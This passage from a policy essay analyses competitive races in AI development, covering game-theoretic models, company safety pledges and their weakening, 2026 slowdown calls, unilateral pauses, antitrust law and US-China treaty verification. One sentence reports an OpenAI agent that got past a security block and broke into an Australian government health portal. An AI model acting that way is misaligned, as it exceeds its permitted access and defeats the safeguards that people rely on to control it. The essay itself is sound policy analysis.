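45 − 0.1D > 9.8 − 0.092D, which means D is less than 4,400

Between those values, each company wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If D is 1,000, each company gets 29 if both are careful and −55 if both rush, and neither can gain by rushing while the other is careful. They may still both rush, because each fears that the other will. At that D, a company should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that its rival will be. If D is 500, that chance has to be at least 89%.

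D can reach 444, more than four times the prize, only if the people in charge also care about their own lives or other people's, because a company cannot lose more money than it has. Several heads of AI companies say that they fear a catastrophe, which would put them in the assurance game if they act on that fear. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will put D near zero and rush whatever the others do. One such sceptic can lead rivals to rush even if they would all prefer to go slower, because even a company with a D of 1,000 does better to rush than to be the only careful one, which would leave it at −82.2.

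### When information makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams to build the first AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, wins the race, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity and ranges from 0, when the team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

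Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's skill, including its own. If one team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the team gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the extra danger lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

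Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which teams know their own skill or everybody's. With μ at 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any skill levels | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

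More rivals and more hostility between them make these races more dangerous. Surprisingly, so does more information. A team that knows it is weak will take risks with safety because it has little chance of winning otherwise. If every team knows all the skill levels, the leader cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close behind. Teams that don't know any skill levels, including their own, have neither of these reasons to take risks.

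This complicates the case for more openness from AI companies, because rivals can learn who is ahead from benchmark scores, METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving, and the loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026. But the model deals with information about skill. In the two-company game, a company becomes careful when it learns that its rival is careful, so evidence about safeguards can make a race safer. An evaluator working inside a company could report in detail on the company's precautions and say much less about its progress.

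Armstrong and colleagues note that keeping progress secret can also get in the way of building trust. Public talk of a winner-take-all race may itself make cooperation harder, according to *ai race*, an online reference entry.

The percentages in the table are only illustrations. In the model, the first team to finish takes everything, whereas several AI companies have shared the market for years. At full enmity, the teams in the model also consider human extinction no worse than losing to a competitor. People who run AI companies presumably don't feel that way, and the more they fear a disaster, the less safety they would trade for speed.

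### Promises that gave way

Companies' recent behaviour gives the objection a good deal of support. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic held back an early version of its chatbot, Claude, partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and a race began anyway.

In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of superintelligence. It disbanded the team within a year, and *Fortune* reported that the team never received close to that share. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, wrote when he left that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". The episode is evidence of weak commitment, but only indirect evidence about competition, because a company without rivals might also prefer to use its computers for things it can sell.

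Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and gave competition as a reason, which is strong evidence for the objection because the company had built its reputation on caution. In 2023 it had promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The new policy doesn't require even a delay unless Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, so if it is level with one, it can judge the risk of catastrophe significant and still continue. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

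OpenAI's framework has a similar escape clause for when a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Both policies make a company's caution depend on what its rivals do, as it would in the assurance game. Anthropic's policy can also push it towards more care, since the company promised, according to *Time*, to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts.

Competition has undermined caution in other industries too. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid while trying to catch up with Airbus. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The disaster cost Boeing more than $20 billion, but the prospect of a huge loss had not made the company careful enough. Boeing's regulator had handed much of the safety work to the company's own employees.

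### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally.

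The statement did not call for any company to slow down immediately, so the signers' employers gave up nothing. It may still have been useful. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. A worried company has more reason to expect its rivals to be careful if it knows they are worried too.

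Amodei went further in September, when he called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. Martin reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours. Anthropic committed to only one of Amodei's three steps, admitting outside evaluators. The other two, common limits among companies in democratic countries and a global agreement, required others to act. President Trump rejected a slowdown within days.

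The agreement among four rivals does not prove that they are in an assurance game. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also call for everyone to slow down, because it gains whenever its rivals slow down. In the game with no D, a company that rushes gets 81 if it has persuaded its rival to be careful and 45 if it has not. What the companies have given up therefore matters more than what they say, since a cunning company can make the same statements as a worried one.

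Investors gave the companies reasons not to give up much. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above $1 trillion, and that AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's essay. Sam Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing, which is a real sacrifice if the delay lasts. Anthropic continued to prepare for its own listing.

### How little the delays have cost so far

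OpenAI paused training in September in response to a breach of its own safeguards. The pause is therefore better evidence that the company will stop to fix a problem than that it will slow down to prevent one.

The training delay that Anthropic announced on November 30 is a better test because no incident forced it. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, partly to improve security. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in further research was also voluntary. According to Lotz, both companies have acknowledged that such steps put them at a competitive disadvantage.

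The disadvantage seems small. Lifland estimates that the training delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. If the company kept to the 14-day wait while AI takes over AI research, he expects this would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

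Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a more generous calculation and is still appalled. If the point of no return is six generations of Claude away, and nothing advances during the 14-day waits, the policy delays that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but he now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

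These delays refute the claim that competition makes any voluntary restraint impossible, because Anthropic slowed part of its work without waiting for a rival to do the same. So far they are only weak evidence against the more sensible claim that competition keeps restraint too small to matter. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would accept a delay that drove away a large share of its customers, and by early December it was too soon to tell whether even this one had driven any away. No outside body enforces the wait, and Anthropic calls it an experiment, so the company can drop it.

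### Whether a slowdown suits the leaders

EconoTimes lists several ways in which the leading companies might gain from a pause. It could head off stricter legislation, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller competitors from catching up. Companies that have spent enormous sums on their models would have time to recoup some of the money. And if progress was already slowing, companies could make themselves look better by attributing the slowdown to safety.

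The last of these suspicions fits the evidence poorly, since METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models faster than before. The worry about small competitors is more serious. A test that costs $50 million hardly affects a company valued at a trillion dollars but could keep a start-up out of the market. A rule can reduce that problem by applying only to the most capable models, which few small companies build.

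But the public shouldn't reject a slowdown just because it would benefit the companies somewhat. In the two-company game, each company's payoff is 4 higher when both are careful than when both rush, even if neither cares about anyone else. A voluntary agreement would be much less likely to last if the companies gained nothing from it. The public should check whether the terms reduce the danger or only the competition.

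Amodei claims that a company can gain an advantage by being careful, even without an agreement with its rivals. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company adopts a responsible practice and its rivals copy it to avoid losing staff, customers or good press. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of such a practice, and that he asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few had done so, he says, the other companies almost always took more interest in the practice. If he is right, the objection relies on a false assumption that a careful company loses its best people.

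Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they want the job. He also points out that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race for superintelligence as well as a race to the top. Amodei admits that leading the field gives his company more influence over others but also speeds everyone up. Staff and customers can reward a visible practice that requires little sacrifice, such as publishing a safety report, but it is much less clear that they would reward a company for falling a year behind.

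### Whether one company should stop alone

*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) argues against a position that the blogger Scott Alexander calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Its supporters hold that companies that take the danger seriously must stop whether or not others do, and that their employees should quit. Alexander prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A and hopes would last decades. If that fails, his Plan C is for the companies most concerned about safety to stay ahead and then pause together at the last moment. A joint lead of six months would give them six months to work on safety with AI systems on the brink of superintelligence. He argues that if they had stopped earlier, they would have no lead left to use.

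Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander chose the weakest form of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, one company stops its frontier training runs and perhaps its smaller research on capabilities. It moves the staff to safety work and products instead of dismissing them. If others do not pause in response, the company resumes training.

The two-company game gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose D is 1,000 and both companies are rushing, so each expects −55. If one pauses and the rival follows, both become careful and each expects 29. If the rival doesn't follow, the first company starts rushing again, but its chance of winning has fallen from 50% to 40% and it now expects −64. The pause therefore risks 9 to gain 84, and is worth trying if the chance that the rival will follow is at least about 10%. A company that switched to care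 permanently would expect −82.2 if its rival kept rushing, so it would need a chance of at least about 24%.

A rival may be less likely to follow a temporary pause, however, because it can keep working until the pause ends and benefit from the extra lead. A permanent commitment gives a rival that is worried about the danger a better reason to match it. If the rival is not worried, neither kind of pause will persuade it to stop, and a temporary one does less damage to the company that paused. Much of the dispute therefore depends on who the rivals are. Alexander is thinking of companies that do not believe in the danger, while Irving's proposal is most promising among companies that have already said they would like to slow down.

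Irving argues that a promise to pause if others do is no easier to obtain than a pause that one company starts by itself. A company that pauses first can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, while one that has promised to follow must decide whether its rivals have really paused. That may be unclear if, for example, a rival has stopped its largest training run but is still buying chips and testing new methods. Irving says companies tend not to act on such ambiguous evidence.

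Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects to Plan C itself, arguing that it is effectively the same as a cruder plan to win the race because "we are the good guys". He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and it would be bad if every company raced because it trusted itself most. The industry's history supports him to some extent, since each new company added a competitor. OpenAI's founders worried about Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over differences about safety, and Musk started xAI after falling out with OpenAI.

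Alexander answered that he does want a bargain. In the reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. He accepts that those companies may fail to agree, which is a large concession because Plan C is a race without the late pause.

The effect on politics is harder to model as a game. The critical reply to Anthropic argues that a unilateral pause would alarm governments, much as Anthropic's disclosure of its Mythos model's hacking ability alerted them to the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, makes a similar case for employees who resign and explain why. Amodei's call for a slowdown came days after Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation from Anthropic. Other events also contributed, including the attack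 on Hugging Face, so nobody can say how much the resignation did. Mowshowitz nevertheless agrees with Alexander that people should prepare for the failure of a global pause, and thinks moderate forms of stopping and speaking out would probably help even then.

### Law, liability and permission to cooperate

A law can change the payoffs for every company under it, including those that do not believe in the danger. In the game with no D, if every company that rushes is caught, a penalty of more than 35.2 makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of those that rush, the penalty has to exceed 70.4. Each company then has to trust the inspectors rather than its rivals' good intentions.

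Amodei's proposed legislation would make every company wait 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successors, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Lifland expects this rule to delay the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Häggström objects that Amodei should adopt the longer wait now, without a guarantee that others will do the same. The gap between the 14 days Anthropic accepts alone and the 60 to 90 it would accept for everyone is a fair but rough measure of how much competition limits its restraint.

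Amodei also wants the government to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies devote to AI research. Blocking models requires judging the safety of each one, and the methods for that are still poor. A cap would leave less room for dispute, but a company could partly evade it by using its computers more efficiently.

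Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause. Amodei would base it on fault and would not let a company escape it merely by complying with AI legislation. Suppose a company that rushed and caused a disaster owed damages of L, while a careful company owed nothing. When both rush, each has a 5% chance of winning and causing a disaster, so L must be more than 704 to make care the better choice. That is twenty times the certain penalty of 35.2, because a company that rushes has only a one in twenty chance of having to pay.

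Few companies could pay seven times the value of the prize. If a company had assets of 300, rushing against a careful rival would still be worth 54, more than the 49 it could get by being careful. Compulsory insurance would help with disasters that insurers could cover, and it would give insurers a reason to inspect their customers. For harms too large to insure, the penalty has to come before the disaster.

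Companies could also agree to go slower, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, and safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. A judge could treat an agreement between AI companies to hold back better models in much the same way, whereas a shared method of testing for safety would be easier to defend. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

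Even offering to coordinate with a competitor can lead to legal action. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, after it used a call with investors to signal that it would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. A chief executive who publicly promises to pause if two named competitors do so might face a similar complaint. A company that stops on its own, as Irving proposes, runs less legal risk because it has made no agreement with anyone.

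Congress could exempt agreements on the pace of AI development from antitrust law. As a precedent, the government used the Defense Production Act during the Covid pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate under official oversight, with some protection from antitrust claims. The AI exemption should cover safety and pace but not prices or wages, and officials should attend the companies' meetings, because companies could easily use a slowdown as cover for a cartel.

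Allowing companies to agree on restraint would be enough only if each company feared a disaster enough to keep its word once they could check on one another. A company without that fear would still gain by signing the agreement and then rushing, so penalties would be needed to deter it. But American penalties would leave developers in China free to continue.

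## The objection that rivalry between countries defeats restraint

If Congress used fines to slow American AI companies down, Chinese companies could carry on, because Congress has no power over them. The country that leads when AI systems can design new weapons or break into any network might gain a military advantage that no other country could later overcome. A treaty would not necessarily help, because a government could sign it and keep training models in secret. In September 2026 Amodei gave part of this argument as a reason to keep building AI, since not doing so may place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

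The objection makes three claims: that China would keep racing, that a Chinese victory would be worse than the risk added by racing, and that neither country could check whether the other was keeping an agreement. People who want the United States to slow down alone have to answer the first two. The third matters only if the countries slow down together.

### Whether China would race on

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Much of the talk of a race comes from the United States. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Chinese government's main AI plan, from August 2025, instead sets targets for how widely people and businesses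 use AI.

China's leaders also say they want AI kept under control. Xi Jinping told Trump at their meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, that the two countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and make sure AI always stays under human control, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. This is weak evidence of what China would do, because a country that is behind in AI gains from a general slowdown whether or not it fears the technology.

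Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than those in the government's plan. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence in September 2025, with more than $53 billion in investment. An American think tank used the same example to argue against a moratorium.

All this evidence comes from a period when American companies were racing, so nobody has seen what China would do if American companies stopped. Its government might speed up development once it had a chance to lead. But its companies might slow down, because they would have fewer American advances to copy.

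### The size of the American lead

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. *Agreements Have a Clock* puts the gap at 12 months. Both figures are rough, but in late 2026 the best Chinese models are still months, not years, behind the best American ones.

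The gap in chips is probably wider. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending American export limits, so he had a reason to stress the gap. A company with fewer chips can still train a competitive model by using better methods, but it will have more trouble running that model for millions of customers or running thousands of copies to do AI research.

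Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, including GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack. Bessent called some Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them. No agreement could recall the copies people have already downloaded. Restraint at the frontier could still be worthwhile, because the open models are less capable than the systems a slowdown would delay, but these models shorten the time before other countries can build something similar.

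### Whether losing would be worse than the added risk

Suppose that racing raises the chance of human extinction from 5% to 15% and lowers the chance of a Chinese victory from 60% to 20%. Racing then adds 10 percentage points to the risk of extinction and takes 40 off the risk of a Chinese victory, so it is worthwhile only if a Chinese victory would be at least a quarter as bad as extinction.

People will disagree about how much extra risk of extinction is worth accepting to keep a rival country from winning. Scholars of the realist school assume that a state considers being at an enemy's mercy as bad as being destroyed, and a government that thinks this way would race given these figures. Arthur Compton took the opposite view during the atomic bomb project, when he said it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. People in Brazil or Kenya may care much less than Americans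 about which country wins, but they would face the extra risk too.

A country that lost the AI race might also lose less than the objection assumes. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countries could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to steal any advantage before long. If they are right, the losing country would lose wealth and influence but keep its independence, so avoiding that loss would justify less risk.

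### The argument that a race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions of people who favour a race and argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. There are two:

- The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, large enough to overcome even its rivals' nuclear weapons.
- Governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

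If both are true, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. Rivals might not attack if they did not understand the stakes, but that contradicts the assumption that governments do understand them. The leader could not keep the project secret, because the data centres would be too big to hide. Rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but then the leader could not be sure of winning.

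A country that finished the project without a war would have to control a hastily built system strong enough to defeat a superpower. If it managed to control the system, the few people in charge would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory would probably undermine the democracy it was meant to protect.

They therefore treat the race as a trust dilemma, or assurance game, like the one between companies. Each country prefers restraint if the other will join it. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. On these figures, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will, so inspections could be worthwhile even if they missed a lot.

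That result depends on giving a country that holds back alone a payoff of 0, only slightly worse than the 1 that each country gets from a race. But Katzke and Futerman assume that such a country ends up at its rival's mercy. If that payoff is −50 instead, a country should hold back only if it is at least 86% sure that its rival will too. The belief in a decisive advantage makes a race more dangerous, but it also increases the danger of trusting a rival that cheats.

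Their paper includes a case in which racing makes sense. In that case, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore prefers the 10% risk. An agreement reliable enough to cut the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision.

Roussel and colleagues ask when a moratorium would serve each country's own interests. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a safe victory is worth 1. In a simplified version, the two countries are evenly matched, a country that races alone always wins, and the loser gets nothing. If both hold back, each has an even chance of winning safely, so holding back is worth 0.5 to each. Racing against a rival that holds back is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, where C is the harm from a catastrophe,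 measured on the same scale. Neither country gains by breaking the moratorium if C is above about 2.3. If the loser still gets half the value of winning, that threshold falls to about 0.7.

The harm of extinction would surely exceed 2.3 times the value of winning, so governments that believed in a 15% risk would have a selfish reason to keep a moratorium, though they might still race out of distrust. The full model also includes a case close to what opponents of restraint fear, in which the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway, and the follower takes more risk to overtake it.

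The argument that a race defeats itself works against people who want superintelligence for military dominance. It is weaker against those who expect AI to strengthen a country gradually, as electricity did, because a rival would then have little reason to start a war over a training run. The danger of losing control of the AI would still remain.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, argued that fear of sabotage could restrain the race even without a treaty. Their argument has three premises:

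- A state will see a rival's attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its survival, because the rival might use the system to dominate it or might lose control of the system.
- It can detect the project and disable it in time, by hacking the training run or, at worst, by bombing the data centre.
- Its rival knows this.

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that no state will make an open bid for dominance in AI, because rivals would sabotage it. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It recommends making the situation more stable, for example by building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would be less likely to kill civilians and start a wider war.

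The premise about timely detection is the weakest. Unlike a nuclear power, which can retaliate after an attack, a saboteur has to act before the project succeeds, so it must know which training run is the dangerous one. Even AI companies have trouble saying when a model has crossed a threshold. The developer can also keep copies of the weights in several places, so destroying one building may only delay the project. If AI research speeds up, saboteurs will have less time to act.

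Katzke and Futerman consider the same prospect of attack one of the main dangers of a race. Rendall and colleagues add that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side may misjudge who is ahead. Deterrence works best when both sides agree on what would provoke an attack, and reaching that agreement would take much of the same diplomacy as negotiating a treaty.

### A treaty that limits training

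Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted the agreement that they think would prevent superintelligence. The United States and China would lead it and persuade other countries to join. It would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades. People could keep using existing models, but new training would face limits:

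| Calculation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | No restrictions |

The proposed treaty's upper limit on computation is a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra obligations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the treaty would allow.

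The checks would rely mostly on tracking chips, because developers need thousands of expensive ones to train a frontier model and only a few companies can make them. Governments would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and spies. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored data centre. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

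Someone cheating with 16 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about two years to reach the treaty's upper limit. But they could pass 10²² operations, the threshold for requiring approval, in about a week, so the treaty could not reliably enforce its approval rule on small groups of chips.

Better training methods would weaken the limits over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that each year developers need only a third as much computation as the year before to reach the same ability. At that rate, in just over four years a training run of 10²² operations could match what a run of 10²⁴ achieves today. Epoch AI estimates a faster, sixfold saving each year, which would shorten this to about two and a half years. The treaty would therefore also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide.

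Research is harder to monitor than chips. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They acknowledge that a breakthrough might come with little warning, and that an entirely different approach to AI might need so few chips that nobody would notice. AI systems that do research add to the problem, because a government could use them to make progress in secret with very few human experts.

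Inspections also cannot stop a government that breaks the treaty openly. Because the treaty would leave existing chips in place, such a government could start a large training run quickly. The other members could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project themselves, which would bring back the danger of war.

The drafters list further drawbacks. The world would give up benefits from better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might learn secrets, and governments could abuse the power to monitor data centres and researchers. But the drafters think an unregulated race would concentrate power even more. They concede that no government yet has the political will to sign.

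Katzke and Futerman cite research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that helps judge whether such checks are feasible. Coe and Vaynman found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also reveal military secrets. Arms control works best when inspectors can tell a weapon from a civilian product and the technology is not spread throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to meet both conditions. In 2026 that expectation looks optimistic for the steps leading up to such a project, because companies use similar chips, often in the same buildings, to train models and to serve customers.

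### What earlier agreements checked

| Agreement | What the parties check | Who cheated | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | Governments report production and trade each year | Factories in eastern China | Scientists measured the gas in the air |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | International inspectors check declared nuclear material in countries without the bomb | Iraq, North Korea and others | War, inspections and intelligence |
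| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Nothing | The Soviet Union | Defectors, then an official admission |

The Montreal Protocol phased out nearly all the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell. The cheating lasted for years without causing a disaster because ozone loss builds up slowly. Compliance was also fairly cheap because companies had good substitutes for the banned chemicals. But a secret AI project would not release a gas that scientists could detect, and a country seeking dominance has no obvious substitute for superintelligence.

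Some countries have been strongly tempted to break or stay out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq hid a weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. A treaty can therefore slow the spread of a weapon even if some countries cheat. But the nuclear treaty let five powers, including the United States and China, keep their weapons, whereas an AI treaty would have to restrain the most powerful countries.

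The Biological Weapons Convention is the best precedent for this objection. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation disguised as a civilian research body. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

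AI training equipment, like biology equipment, has both peaceful and dangerous uses. But AI training, like nuclear technology, needs rare, expensive supplies from a few factories. That need makes a large training run easier to detect than a germ laboratory, but only as long as dangerous systems need large training runs.

### Whether a slowdown in one country is enough

The AI Futures Project and Amodei both want American companies to go slower, but they disagree about how much the United States can achieve alone. Lifland reads Amodei's November essay as implying that the right choices at home could make the risk "very small", though he admits that Amodei does not say this outright. Amodei had also called for a global agreement in September. Lifland thinks the slowdown must last many years, far longer than the American lead, so China would have to take part.

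He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He suggests two possible deals, one of which is the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

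Unless China also slows down, the size of the American lead limits how much time either plan can gain. If the United States is six months ahead and China keeps its present pace, a six-month pause would use up the lead, and so would a year at half speed, which also delays American progress by six months. A domestic slowdown would then fall short of the extra year or two of alignment work that Amodei hopes for.

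China's progress might slow if its companies depend on copying American advances, or if export limits and better security keep them from catching up. But measures meant to hold China back also make its trust harder to win. According to AsiaOne, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips rented in foreign data centres, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

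### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, describes a first round of talks on AI between Chinese and American officials in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Xi and Trump agreed to begin a new government dialogue.

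They gave it a definite form when Xi visited Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists commitments to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to have a channel through which the governments can contact each other about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments announced the channel, and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), the leaders' public positions remained far apart, with Xi urging safeguards and Trump resisting curbs.

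Xinhua's Chinese report on the November 19 meeting in Shenzhen says the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, but lists no new commitment on AI. At the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AI chips and export controls remained in dispute, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

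In a television interview the next day, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own and that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Xinhua's report includes Xi's general call for human control but no such agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Even if both governments keep to it, the reported agreement would restrict how armies use AI but leave companies free to train whatever they like.

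The incident channel is more modest but may be more useful. CCTV News reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting medical data got past a security block and broke into an Australian government health portal. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese hospital or power company, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick and credible explanation through the channel could prevent retaliation.

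CCTV News compares the channel to the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union opened in August 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline did not limit any weapons, but the two countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later. Scher and colleagues also expect an AI treaty to begin with measures to build confidence and share information. The September commitments could be such a start, although neither government has yet agreed to limit training or admit inspectors.
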